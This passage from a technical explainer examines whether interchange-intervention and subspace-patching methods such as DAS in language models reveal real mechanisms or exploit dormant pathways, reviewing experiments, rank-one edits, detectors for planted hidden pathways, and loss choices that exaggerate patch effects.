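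One direction might also be too few to capture how the MLP represents position, so Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces at both sites. They tested these by splitting each of the 100 directions into its read and ignored parts and patching all 200 parts together. This is like patching the first two units of the toy network together, so any effect that comes from mixing the parts should disappear.

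| Site | Drop with 100 directions | Drop after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 62% | 17% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 190% | 200% |

The larger MLP subspace had a somewhat stronger effect than the single direction but, unlike the residual subspace, it depended on the mixture in the same way. Adding dimensions therefore doesn't protect against the problem. An experimenter can extend any such direction into a larger subspace by adding directions along which the activations hardly differ between the prompts, since patching those changes almost nothing.

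In the most telling test, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about the same size as the real MLP's. Replacing the real MLP might have made the model produce nonsense, so they left it in place and ran the random one separately. They trained a direction in the random MLP's activations and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the direction in the real MLP did. A random MLP hasn't learned anything about names, so the patch seems to need only an MLP in the right place. A successful patch in this layer is therefore poor evidence that the real MLP has learned anything about names.

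### Why the residual stream may be safer

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on activation bottlenecks, particularly the residual stream. When an experimenter patches an MLP, the real signal can bypass the patch through the residual stream. Patching the residual stream itself prevents this at the patched token position, because everything that earlier layers have computed there passes through the patched vector.

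This argument doesn't rule out the problem completely. The toy network's three hidden units are also a bottleneck, because the output depends on nothing else, but the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works there. A residual-stream patch is certain to be safe only if the stream has no suitable pair of disconnected and dormant directions. The stream is better than the MLP in this respect, since Makelov and colleagues found that every direction in the stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component. But a direction can still be irrelevant to the heads that perform a particular task.

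They therefore checked the residual direction in several other ways. They used the query matrices of the three name movers as a stand-in for the part of the residual stream that matters. Together, these matrices respond to 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

- The component of the direction within those 192 dimensions had a length of 0.91, where the whole direction has a length of 1. For a random direction, it would be about 0.5.
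- The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction that most shifts the name movers' attention. For two random directions, the typical size is about 0.03.
- The two name orders were clearly separated along both directions.
- Of all the heads and MLPs they examined, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the direction for the two name orders. The layer 8 MLP didn't.
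- Training on only some of the S-inhibition heads gave similar directions.

The gradient direction also passed the splitting test, with a drop of 111.5% for the whole direction and 106.5% for the part that is read. On samples of ordinary web text, the learned direction tended to be active at words that come before a repeated name. The web-text result is weaker evidence because the researchers chose samples with especially high or low activations.

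Together, these checks are good evidence that the model uses the residual direction. The best of them required already knowing which heads write the position signal and which read it. For a behaviour without a known circuit, an experimenter would have to find such heads first. Even this direction had a larger effect when patched than the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this can happen when the rest of the state pushes the output the opposite way.

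*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to patch the residual stream and adds a second safeguard. Its method divides the state into parts that carry as little information about each other as possible, instead of searching for subspaces with a large patching effect. Replacing one part is then less likely to create an unusual combination of values. In the toy network, the values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so this method wouldn't separate them. But the first and third units are always equal too, so the same criterion would count against isolating the third unit, which does carry the signal.

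### Patching facts

The second experiment concerned factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues took the first 1,000 examples from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's factual knowledge, and kept the facts the model recalled correctly. They then formed 40 pairs from these facts, across eight relations. In a typical pair, the base prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source prompt is "The Colosseum is in", so a successful patch makes the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris".

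For each pair and each layer they tested, they trained a direction in the MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the subject. Patching along this direction very often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they patched only the part of the direction that passes through the output matrix, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

As expected, the part of the direction that the model reads was again relatively dormant. Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with this part, but about 0.9 with the part that the model ignores. If the two parts were about equally long, the ignored part supplied roughly 70% of the variation that the patch used.

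This result is more extreme than the one for IOI, but less general. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object to this design because a direction with thousands of adjustable entries can easily fit one pair. The experiment shows that an optimiser can find a working direction in MLPs that have little effect when patched as a whole, but not that it would find the same kind of direction if the direction had to work for many facts.

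### The link to rank-one weight edits

These results also bear on a method for changing what a model knows. After their causal-tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a fact by altering the output matrix W of one MLP:

W_edited = W + a bᵀ

The edit adds (b · h) a to the MLP's output for any hidden activation h. The vector b determines how strongly the edit responds to each activation, and the vector a determines what it adds. ROME chooses both vectors so that the subject's activation produces the new answer while other activations change as little as possible.

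A patch along one direction v also adds a single vector to the MLP's output:

W h_patched − W h_base = (v · (h_source − h_base)) W v

Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch of this kind, there is a rank-one edit with exactly the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. The edit sets a to the vector on the right of the equation and uses any b for which b · h_base = 1.

In the toy network, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 added 4 to the output. An equivalent edit uses a = 4 and b = (1/2, 0, 1/2), which changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 3). The base input of 1 now gives 5, as it did with the patch. But the edit is permanent and applies to every input, so an input of 2 gives 10. In a language model, the edit applies at every token, while the patch applies at only one. Makelov and colleagues compared the two on the pairs of facts and found negligible differences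 in how the model answered.

The reverse also holds approximately. Given an edit made with ROME, one can look for a vector v such that removing (v · h) v from every activation h has nearly the same effect. The vector has to be allowed any length, because an ordinary patch, which uses a vector of length 1, was often too weak to match the edit. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the two interventions raised the probability of the new answer by very similar amounts, and they also changed the MLP's output by very similar amounts overall.

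The vector v again had a part that W ignores because it lies in W's nullspace. When the researchers removed that part, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The match with ROME therefore depends heavily on variation in the nullspace.

Dormant pathways could explain an earlier result. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that rank-one edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing gives little sign that the model stores the fact. An edit that works through a dormant pathway needs only an MLP that receives information about the subject and can write something that changes the answer, whether or not that MLP stores the fact.

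An edit can work through a dormant pathway and still be a good edit, since its purpose is to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. The experiments don't show that the fact was absent from that layer either, because an edit could also succeed in a layer that does store the fact. They measured only the edited fact and the overall size of the change, not whether related facts changed consistently.

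### Splitting a direction to test it

The test that Makelov and colleagues used can be applied to any direction learned in an MLP's hidden activations.

1. Train the direction v, then measure its patching effect on new pairs of prompts.
2. Split v using the MLP's output matrix W and its pseudoinverse W⁺. The part read is W⁺Wv, and the part ignored is v minus the part read.
3. Scale each part to length 1 and patch along each one separately.
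4. Patch the MLP's whole hidden activation.
5. Compare the four effects, and check how far apart the two groups of prompts are along each part.

Patching the ignored part must have no effect, so if it has one, there is an error in the code. If patching the part that is read keeps most of the effect of patching v, the direction probably doesn't depend on a dormant pathway. If the effect mostly disappears, and the prompts differ mainly along the ignored part, the patch was using variation that the model can't normally use. There is no fixed threshold, but the losses for the two directions in the IOI experiment were far apart, at 71% and 9%.

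Patching the whole MLP helps show whether the component matters, but it isn't enough by itself, because a small effect could also mean that the component contains two real signals that cancel out.

The scaling in the third step is easy to overlook, but without it, a part of length 0.75 gives a patch only 0.75² = 0.56 times as strong, so even a direction the model really uses could seem to fail. Wu and colleagues note that the original code includes this step.

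The experimenter can extend the test to a subspace with several directions by splitting each one and patching all the parts together, as in the 100-dimensional test. In the residual stream, no single matrix determines what later layers read, so the experimenter has to choose a set of heads that matter for the task and use their query matrices. A poor choice of heads makes the result less reliable. This version of the test also leaves out what heads read from the stream through their keys and values.

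The test also works only on a component with many outputs. The toy network has just one, so the part read always points along (0, 2, 1), whatever the starting direction. Patching along (0, 2, 1) gives the full effect, so even (1, 1, 0)/√2 would pass. A milder version of this problem can occur in a real MLP. The output matrix may read part of a direction and write it to the residual stream, where no later component uses it for the task. That part still counts as read, so a direction can pass even if much of its variation comes from something irrelevant to the answer.

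## Whether dormant-pathway effects are illusions, and how common they are

Wu and colleagues accept the algebra behind these experiments but reject the word "illusion". They think a patch that works through a dormant direction reveals a fact about how the network represents information, and that a good method should find such facts. They also think the evidence from real language models is weak. If they are right, failing the splitting test is no reason to discard a direction.

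### The splitting test on the toy network

Their technical argument applies the test to the toy network, whose hidden state is (x, 0, x) and whose output weights are (0, 2, 1). The third unit carries the input to the output, so Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the genuine direction. The output depends only on the part of this direction that lies along (0, 2, 1), which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third unit gives an output of 5, but patching only that part gives 1.8. The genuine direction loses 80% of its effect, so it seems to fail the test.

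This calculation leaves out the rescaling step. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that including it would make the loss even larger, but the arithmetic shows that doing so removes the loss.

| Direction | Output, whole direction | Output, part read at its original length | Output, part read at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the direction that relies on the dormant unit keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine direction. With rescaling, both directions keep their full effect, as any direction would in a network with a single output. The 1.8 therefore isn't a counterexample to the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small.

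Wu and colleagues also correctly point out that natural activations vary in many directions, and that nothing prevents some of that variation from lying in directions that the next layer ignores. In GPT-2 Small, on average, three quarters of the squared length of even a single neuron's axis lies in the ignored directions, so a large ignored part is not evidence against a direction.

The rescaled test doesn't penalise a direction for this alone. Let v be the direction, r its part read before rescaling, and Δ the difference h_source − h_base. For the change in the MLP's output:

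share of the effect kept = (r · Δ) / (|r|² (v · Δ))

If the two runs differ only along v, this share is 1, no matter how short r is. The share is small only when the runs differ much less along the part read than the effect of the whole patch would suggest. This can happen because the part read is dormant, or because the MLP carries a signal there that other differences between the runs cancel.

### Dormant or cancelling?

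The possibility of cancellation is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues describe the toy network in rotated coordinates, with (1, 1, 0)/√2 as one of the axes. In these coordinates, the network computes x − x + x, and none of the three coordinates is dormant: one carries the input, another cancels it, and the third carries it again. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces one of the copies, which gives x′ − x + x = x′.

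Makelov and colleagues concede the point for the toy network. Their appendix gives another rotation, in which (1, 1, 0)/√2 plays the role of the third unit and the two remaining axes become one disconnected direction and one dormant direction. They call the distinction artificial in this example and say they use it only for exposition.

The same two descriptions fit a real MLP, the one in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It might play no part in the IOI task, or it might contain two subspaces that both carry the position of the repeated name and cancel each other's effects. Patching the whole MLP has only a small effect, which fits both descriptions because the patch would change both subspaces and their effects would still cancel.

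Grant and colleagues give an example of how a patch can upset such a balance. A layer's output is h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and the model's decision depends on its sign. On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the output. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1, even though h₃ and h₄ haven't changed.

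Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is the less likely explanation for the MLP. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, although some whole attention heads do oppose each other, such as the name movers and negative name movers. By their argument, every MLP between two communicating components should also contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. Their best evidence is that DAS found an even stronger direction in the MLP with random weights, which training can't have taught to balance two signals about names.

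Rotating the coordinates is also a weaker objection for a real model. To make the MLP direction look like the normal carrier of the signal, the rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues answer that heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, so mixing them would give a worse explanation. They acknowledge that this answer treats the model's components as meaningful units. The choice of coordinates doesn't affect the narrower question of whether the MLP shifts the answer on ordinary prompts, because its net contribution is small under either description.

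### What the two experiments leave open

Wu and colleagues dismiss the MLP direction because its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 4.2%, compared with the values around 85% they routinely saw in their earlier work on Alpaca. They also object to using the fractional drop in logit difference as a measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the fractional drop is about 50%, even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

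That example starts from a near tie. On a typical IOI test prompt, the patch reduced the odds in favor of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one component, so the logit difference is a reasonable measure here. But an experimenter looking for a high IIA would never have mistaken this direction for the place where the model stores the position.

The factual-recall experiment has the opposite weakness. Its patches often changed the answer, but each direction came from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues add that the hypothesis was trivial, since a program that returns the source prompt's answer fits the results, and they would expect many directions to satisfy it. Held-out test prompts answer the overfitting objection for IOI, but the objection still applies to factual recall, which had no such test.

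Wu and colleagues raise another, less convincing objection, that activations can correlate with a concept without affecting the output, so plots of how well a direction separates two groups of prompts can't support causal claims. Makelov and colleagues also measured causal effects by patching the two parts of the direction separately.

Neither experiment produced a direction that changes most answers, works on new prompts and depends on a dormant pathway. A direction with all three properties would be the main danger for someone using DAS as its developers recommend.

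### States that the model never produces

Grant and colleagues ask more broadly whether the model could have produced the patched state by itself. In the toy network, natural states always have the form (x, 0, x). The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces (3, 2, 1), which doesn't have this form, but neither does (1, 0, 5), the state produced by patching the genuine third unit. An unnatural state is therefore not enough to invalidate a patch.

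Unnatural states are also hard to avoid. Swapping coordinates between natural states always gives a natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is natural. This is because any such combination can be built by starting from a natural state with the right first value and patching in the other values one at a time, each from a natural state that has it. If every swap gives a natural state, the final combination is natural too. If the natural states form a convex shape, that shape must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

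The same reasoning applies to rotated coordinates, and so to DAS. A subspace patch is certain to produce a natural state only if every value in the subspace can occur with every value in the rest of the state. Features that vary together break this condition. The proof doesn't establish how many patches produce unnatural states, or how far those states are from natural ones.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They tested the first two on Llama 3 8B Instruct and the third on the earlier Alpaca setup. They measured how far apart the sets of states were using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, altered states were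 further from natural states than one set of natural states was from another. They stress that this gap doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if the rest of the model computes the same output with or without it. Examples are a change along a direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, and a change in the size of a coordinate when later layers use only its sign. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs.

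They illustrate this with a small network whose three hidden units each output zero when their input is negative. The network's score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. The experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' average states to each class B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
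| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states produce the answer A, but through different units, which can't be seen from the scores alone. One works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class A example, and the other through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state.

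A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the shifted state still gives A in one context but gives a third class, C, in another, where the network wouldn't produce C without the intervention. Testing in several contexts can catch some of these cases, but nobody can test every context.

A divergence that affects the output through an unnatural route may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, but not if the claim is that the model normally uses that direction.

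### Training patches to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a second term to the DAS loss. For each patch, they averaged natural states that already had the variable values the patched state should have. The second term penalises the distance and the angle between the patched state and this average.

In the Alpaca experiment, small weights on this term lowered the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained with a version of the term instead of the usual DAS loss and applied it only to the dimensions that mattered. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was slightly higher (99.9% against 99.7%).

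They also trained subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another. The new loss did better than the usual one. Across 30 trained subspaces, those with larger divergence tended to have lower IIA on the new classes (R² = 0.73). The 30 included subspaces from three losses, so some of this relationship may be due to the choice of loss rather than the divergence.

The method needs a high-level program to identify which natural states to average. It also reduces all divergence, whether harmful or harmless. Grant and colleagues note that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and they leave open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

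### Planting hidden pathways

A detector for patches that work for the wrong reason is hard to test on a real model, because nobody knows in advance which patches those are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to trained models. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet" (are/is), and pronoun choice, as in "The king from Paris said that" (he/she).

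All the interventions changed the residual stream at one token. The planted units were two or four layers later and read the input to an MLP at the final token:

activation = max(0, u · x − b)

x is the MLP's input, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes u · x past b activates it. Each configuration had 24 such units. For half of them, u was a direction in which natural states vary a lot, so an exaggerated natural change could activate them. For the other half, natural states hardly vary along u.

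The pathways affected the output in four ways:

- **Silent:** new units push directly towards particular output tokens.
- **Hijack:** the pathway drives one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the pathway drives 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the pathway drives 128 existing neurons but keeps each one within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The first three make at least one unit behave abnormally. To test whether an intervention depended on the pathways, Liu and Chen switched them off and reran the intervention. They called a success pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers, and called it a wrong-mechanism success if the answer flipped without them.

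### Detecting a pathway by clamping neurons

Their detector works without access to these labels.

1. Run natural prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range at the final token, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin.
3. Run it again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that later layers receive the corrected inputs.
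4. Divide the loss in margin by the median margin on natural prompts.

Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 0.5, and the median natural margin is 3. The score is (4 − 0.5)/3, or about 1.2, so abnormal neuron activity added more than a typical natural margin to the logit difference. A change that has no effect on later layers gets a score of zero.

A variant first replaces each layer's activations with the closest match in a space built from 30 similar natural states. This can detect an unusual combination of neuron activations even when each activation is within its range.

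The table compares these detectors with three measures that use the patched state. Local distance measures how far the state lies from nearby natural states. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. Off-distribution effect, a test proposed by Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of the patched state to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. The numbers, all for the pronoun task, are the chance that a detector scores a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

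| Pathway and model | Local distance | Mahalanobis distance | Off-distribution effect | Clamping | Clamping with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, GPT-2 Small | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Distributed, Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Distributed, Pythia-6.9B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Distributed, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
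| In-range, GPT-2 Small | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| In-range, Pythia-1.4B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| In-range, Pythia-6.9B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| In-range, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the three visible kinds of pathway across both tasks and all models. These high scores are expected, because those pathways produce exactly the abnormal activity that clamping removes. The in-range pathways are a harder test, and no detector reliably beat guessing on them in the pronoun task with Qwen2.5-7B.

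### Why distance at the site fails

Local distance scored below 0.5 in every row, so wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. When they included failed interventions, local distance identified pathway-dominated ones better than chance, but it fails on successful interventions, which are the ones researchers report.

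Distance also responds to harmless changes. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful interventions also flagged 93% to 100% of changes that had no effect on the network. For clamping, the figure was 0%. A learned patch can also be harmful without being unusually large. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that it can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the scale of natural states, because the change it makes is never longer than the full difference between the two runs.

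These results count against a safeguard in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models. The library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from normal activations is above 2, and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This rule gives a genuine mechanism and a dormant pathway the same label whenever both have a large effect. The distance threshold is also very low for activations with many dimensions. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 dimensions, a typical distance is about 64, so the formula as written would flag almost everything.

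### What DAS does when a hidden pathway exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions on models that contained the planted pathways. They tested each direction on pairs of prompts that weren't used to train it. The table gives the share of successes that were pathway-dominated, with a range across the three visible kinds.

| Model | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
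|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successes therefore ran mainly through visible planted pathways, which partly fills the gap left by the earlier experiments. A high IIA on held-out data can't rule out a hidden pathway, because DAS can find a direction that changes most answers on new prompts and still bypasses the model's normal mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the directions succeeded on 87% to 91% of pronoun pairs.

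The percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary models. Liu and Chen made the pathways powerful enough that going past the threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3. DAS used the pathways less for agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the natural signal was strong.

They then made DAS avoid the model's usual signal by excluding the 32 directions in which the states varied most, along with the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, this restricted search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with visible pathways, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

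In GPT-2 Small, adding a penalty on unnatural activity in later MLPs to ordinary DAS cut the pathway-dominated share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty acts on what happens after the patch, whereas the loss from Grant and colleagues acts on the patched state. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes with visible pathways still depended on them. Liu and Chen haven't tested it on larger models.

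### How common the effect is in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran the clamping test on the original models, adding the IOI task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patches, average-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious on any task in any of the four models.

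Restricted DAS gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B. When the search excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the usual DAS direction, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases, but none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The model's real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. This supports Wu and colleagues' point that information can be widely distributed.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the restricted search excluded the one or four directions of greatest variation, about 30% of its successes on agreement were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively), as were 12% to 14% of its successes on pronouns. All of these suspicious successes came from patches at the final token after layer 20. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts, but the patches pushed them outside their usual range. Ordinary DAS at the same place produced only 2 suspicious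 successes out of 808.

These cases are only candidate hidden pathways, because later layers can react to the clamping itself, which may exaggerate the loss in margin. They are still a good reason to distrust a restricted search that succeeds after the obvious directions have been removed.

The low rates elsewhere could be underestimates. In models with planted pathways, the detector used at the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the visible kinds, but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. Unmodified models could therefore rely on unusual combinations of normal-looking neurons much more often than 0.8% of the time. The detector also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other tokens. In the two largest models, it checked only every second MLP layer.

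Liu and Chen also patched only the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as the safer place to patch, so the low rates they found are weak evidence about patches to an MLP's hidden activations. Both Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues expect dormant-pathway effects to be common in those activations, though Wu and colleagues don't call them illusions. In the IOI example, the patched MLP affected the queries of later attention heads, and clamping later MLP neurons probably wouldn't block that route.

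## Comparing a learned subspace with the whole state

Patching a learned direction often changes a model's output more than patching the whole state at the same site, even though the whole state includes that direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, Arora and colleagues found that DAS averaged 10.74 in Pythia-1b, while whole-state patches averaged 4.23. In GPT-2 Small, patching the residual direction for name position also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, but by a smaller margin.

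Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that when patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, most of the extra effect comes from the training loss rather than from the direction isolating the concept more cleanly. They compare every learned direction with the whole-state patch, because that patch involves no training and copies only what the model computed on the source prompt.

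### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the difference between the two states, h_source − h_base. Let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state, where the output is the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. A small change to the state moves the output by the dot product of w and that change. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the state by (d · Δ) d, so:

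effect of d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

effect of the whole state ≈ w · Δ

The changes along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ. To first order, ignoring the curvature of the model's response, their effects therefore add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can then have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number. This is true however the experimenter chose the directions.

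In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, the state has two entries and Δ is (1, 0). The table gives the best direction for each of two gradients and the effect of everything that direction leaves out.

| Gradient w | What the patch copies | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Best direction, at 22.5° | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
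| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Best direction, at 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | The rest | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The second entry is the same in both runs. Patching along the best direction changes it because that direction is tilted, and the rest of the patch changes it back. The negative effect of the rest therefore doesn't indicate a competing mechanism in the model. With the gradient (0, 1), the example has the form of a dormant pathway, because the first entry differs between the runs but the output depends only on the second.

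To cover many pairs of prompts at once, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the gradients and differences in a symmetric matrix:

M = average over pairs of ½(w Δᵀ + Δ wᵀ)

average effect of d ≈ dᵀ M d

average effect of the whole state ≈ trace of M

The trace is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect that any single direction can have. For the gradient (1, 1), M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its trace is 1 and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, matching the table. The largest average effect that a subspace of k directions can have is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues.

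The limit is simpler when all pairs share one gradient direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the average difference between the states, then:

largest effect / whole-state effect ≈ ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is 1.207 at 45°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. Patching along either the gradient direction or the average difference has the same effect as patching the whole state, and only a mixture of the two directions can exceed it. A difference of means points along the average difference, so patching along it should come close to the whole-state effect without exceeding it.

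Sometimes no single direction has a larger average effect than the whole state. Suppose Δ and w are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. The whole-state effect is 1 for each pair, but the average effect of any single direction is at most 0.5.

### How the loss sets the size of the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last layer's output at the final token. This site is a complete cut, so patching the whole state there has exactly the total effect. They used 90 tasks, including CausalGym, IOI and sentiment, and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each loss they compared, they trained directions from the same random starting points.

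With cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, the learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of task and model where some direction's effect could. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When the loss was instead the squared difference from each pair's total effect, the median direction's effect differed from the total effect by only 3.0%.

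Cross-entropy can favour a patch that exaggerates the total effect, while squared error penalises it. Suppose the log odds of the source answer over the base answer are −2 on the base prompt and 2 on the source prompt, so the total effect is 4. If these are the only two answers, a patch with exactly the total effect gives the source answer a probability of 0.88 and a cross-entropy of 0.127. A patch with twice the total effect raises the log odds to 6 and the probability to 0.998, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.002. The squared error in the log odds is 0 for the first patch and 16 for the second.

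Nearly all of the 28 exceptions came from tasks where the base answer was always "ever", a word to which the models gave a very low probability. Making an unlikely word even less likely reduces cross-entropy only slightly, so the learned directions had an effect well below the largest possible.

The whole-state effect could also be low because the prompts differ in a second feature that favours the base answer, and copying the whole state copies that feature too. CausalGym's agreement tasks might have this problem, because their prompts change the noun as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

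DAS still exceeded the total effect on IOI templates held out from training, in all 13 cases with two possible names. Held-out tests exclude effects specific to the training examples, but not an exaggeration that occurs on every example.

Before any training, the angle formula predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model on tasks with two fixed answers. The median angle was 79.7°, which corresponds to a limit of about 3.3 times the total effect. Most of the difference between the two states is therefore at right angles to the direction that determines the answer, so patching a learned subspace can greatly exaggerate the effect.

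Using more directions can make the problem worse. On IOI with twenty names, a single direction never exceeded the total effect, since one direction can't represent twenty names. With 16 directions, DAS produced 1.13 to 1.60 times the total effect in every model.

Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a different loss in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the method patches as DAS does but trains the direction to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it penalises a patch that makes the source answer more probable than it was on the source prompt. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests at the final state, the method's median effect was 0.91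 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95, so the method is less reliable than the medians suggest.

### Patching inside the network

At most sites inside a model, the whole-state patch has only part of the total effect, so the experimenter has to measure how much it has. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in six models with up to one billion parameters, patching the last token of each region of the sentence at every second layer. The DAS patch had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at those sites was 14% of the total effect.

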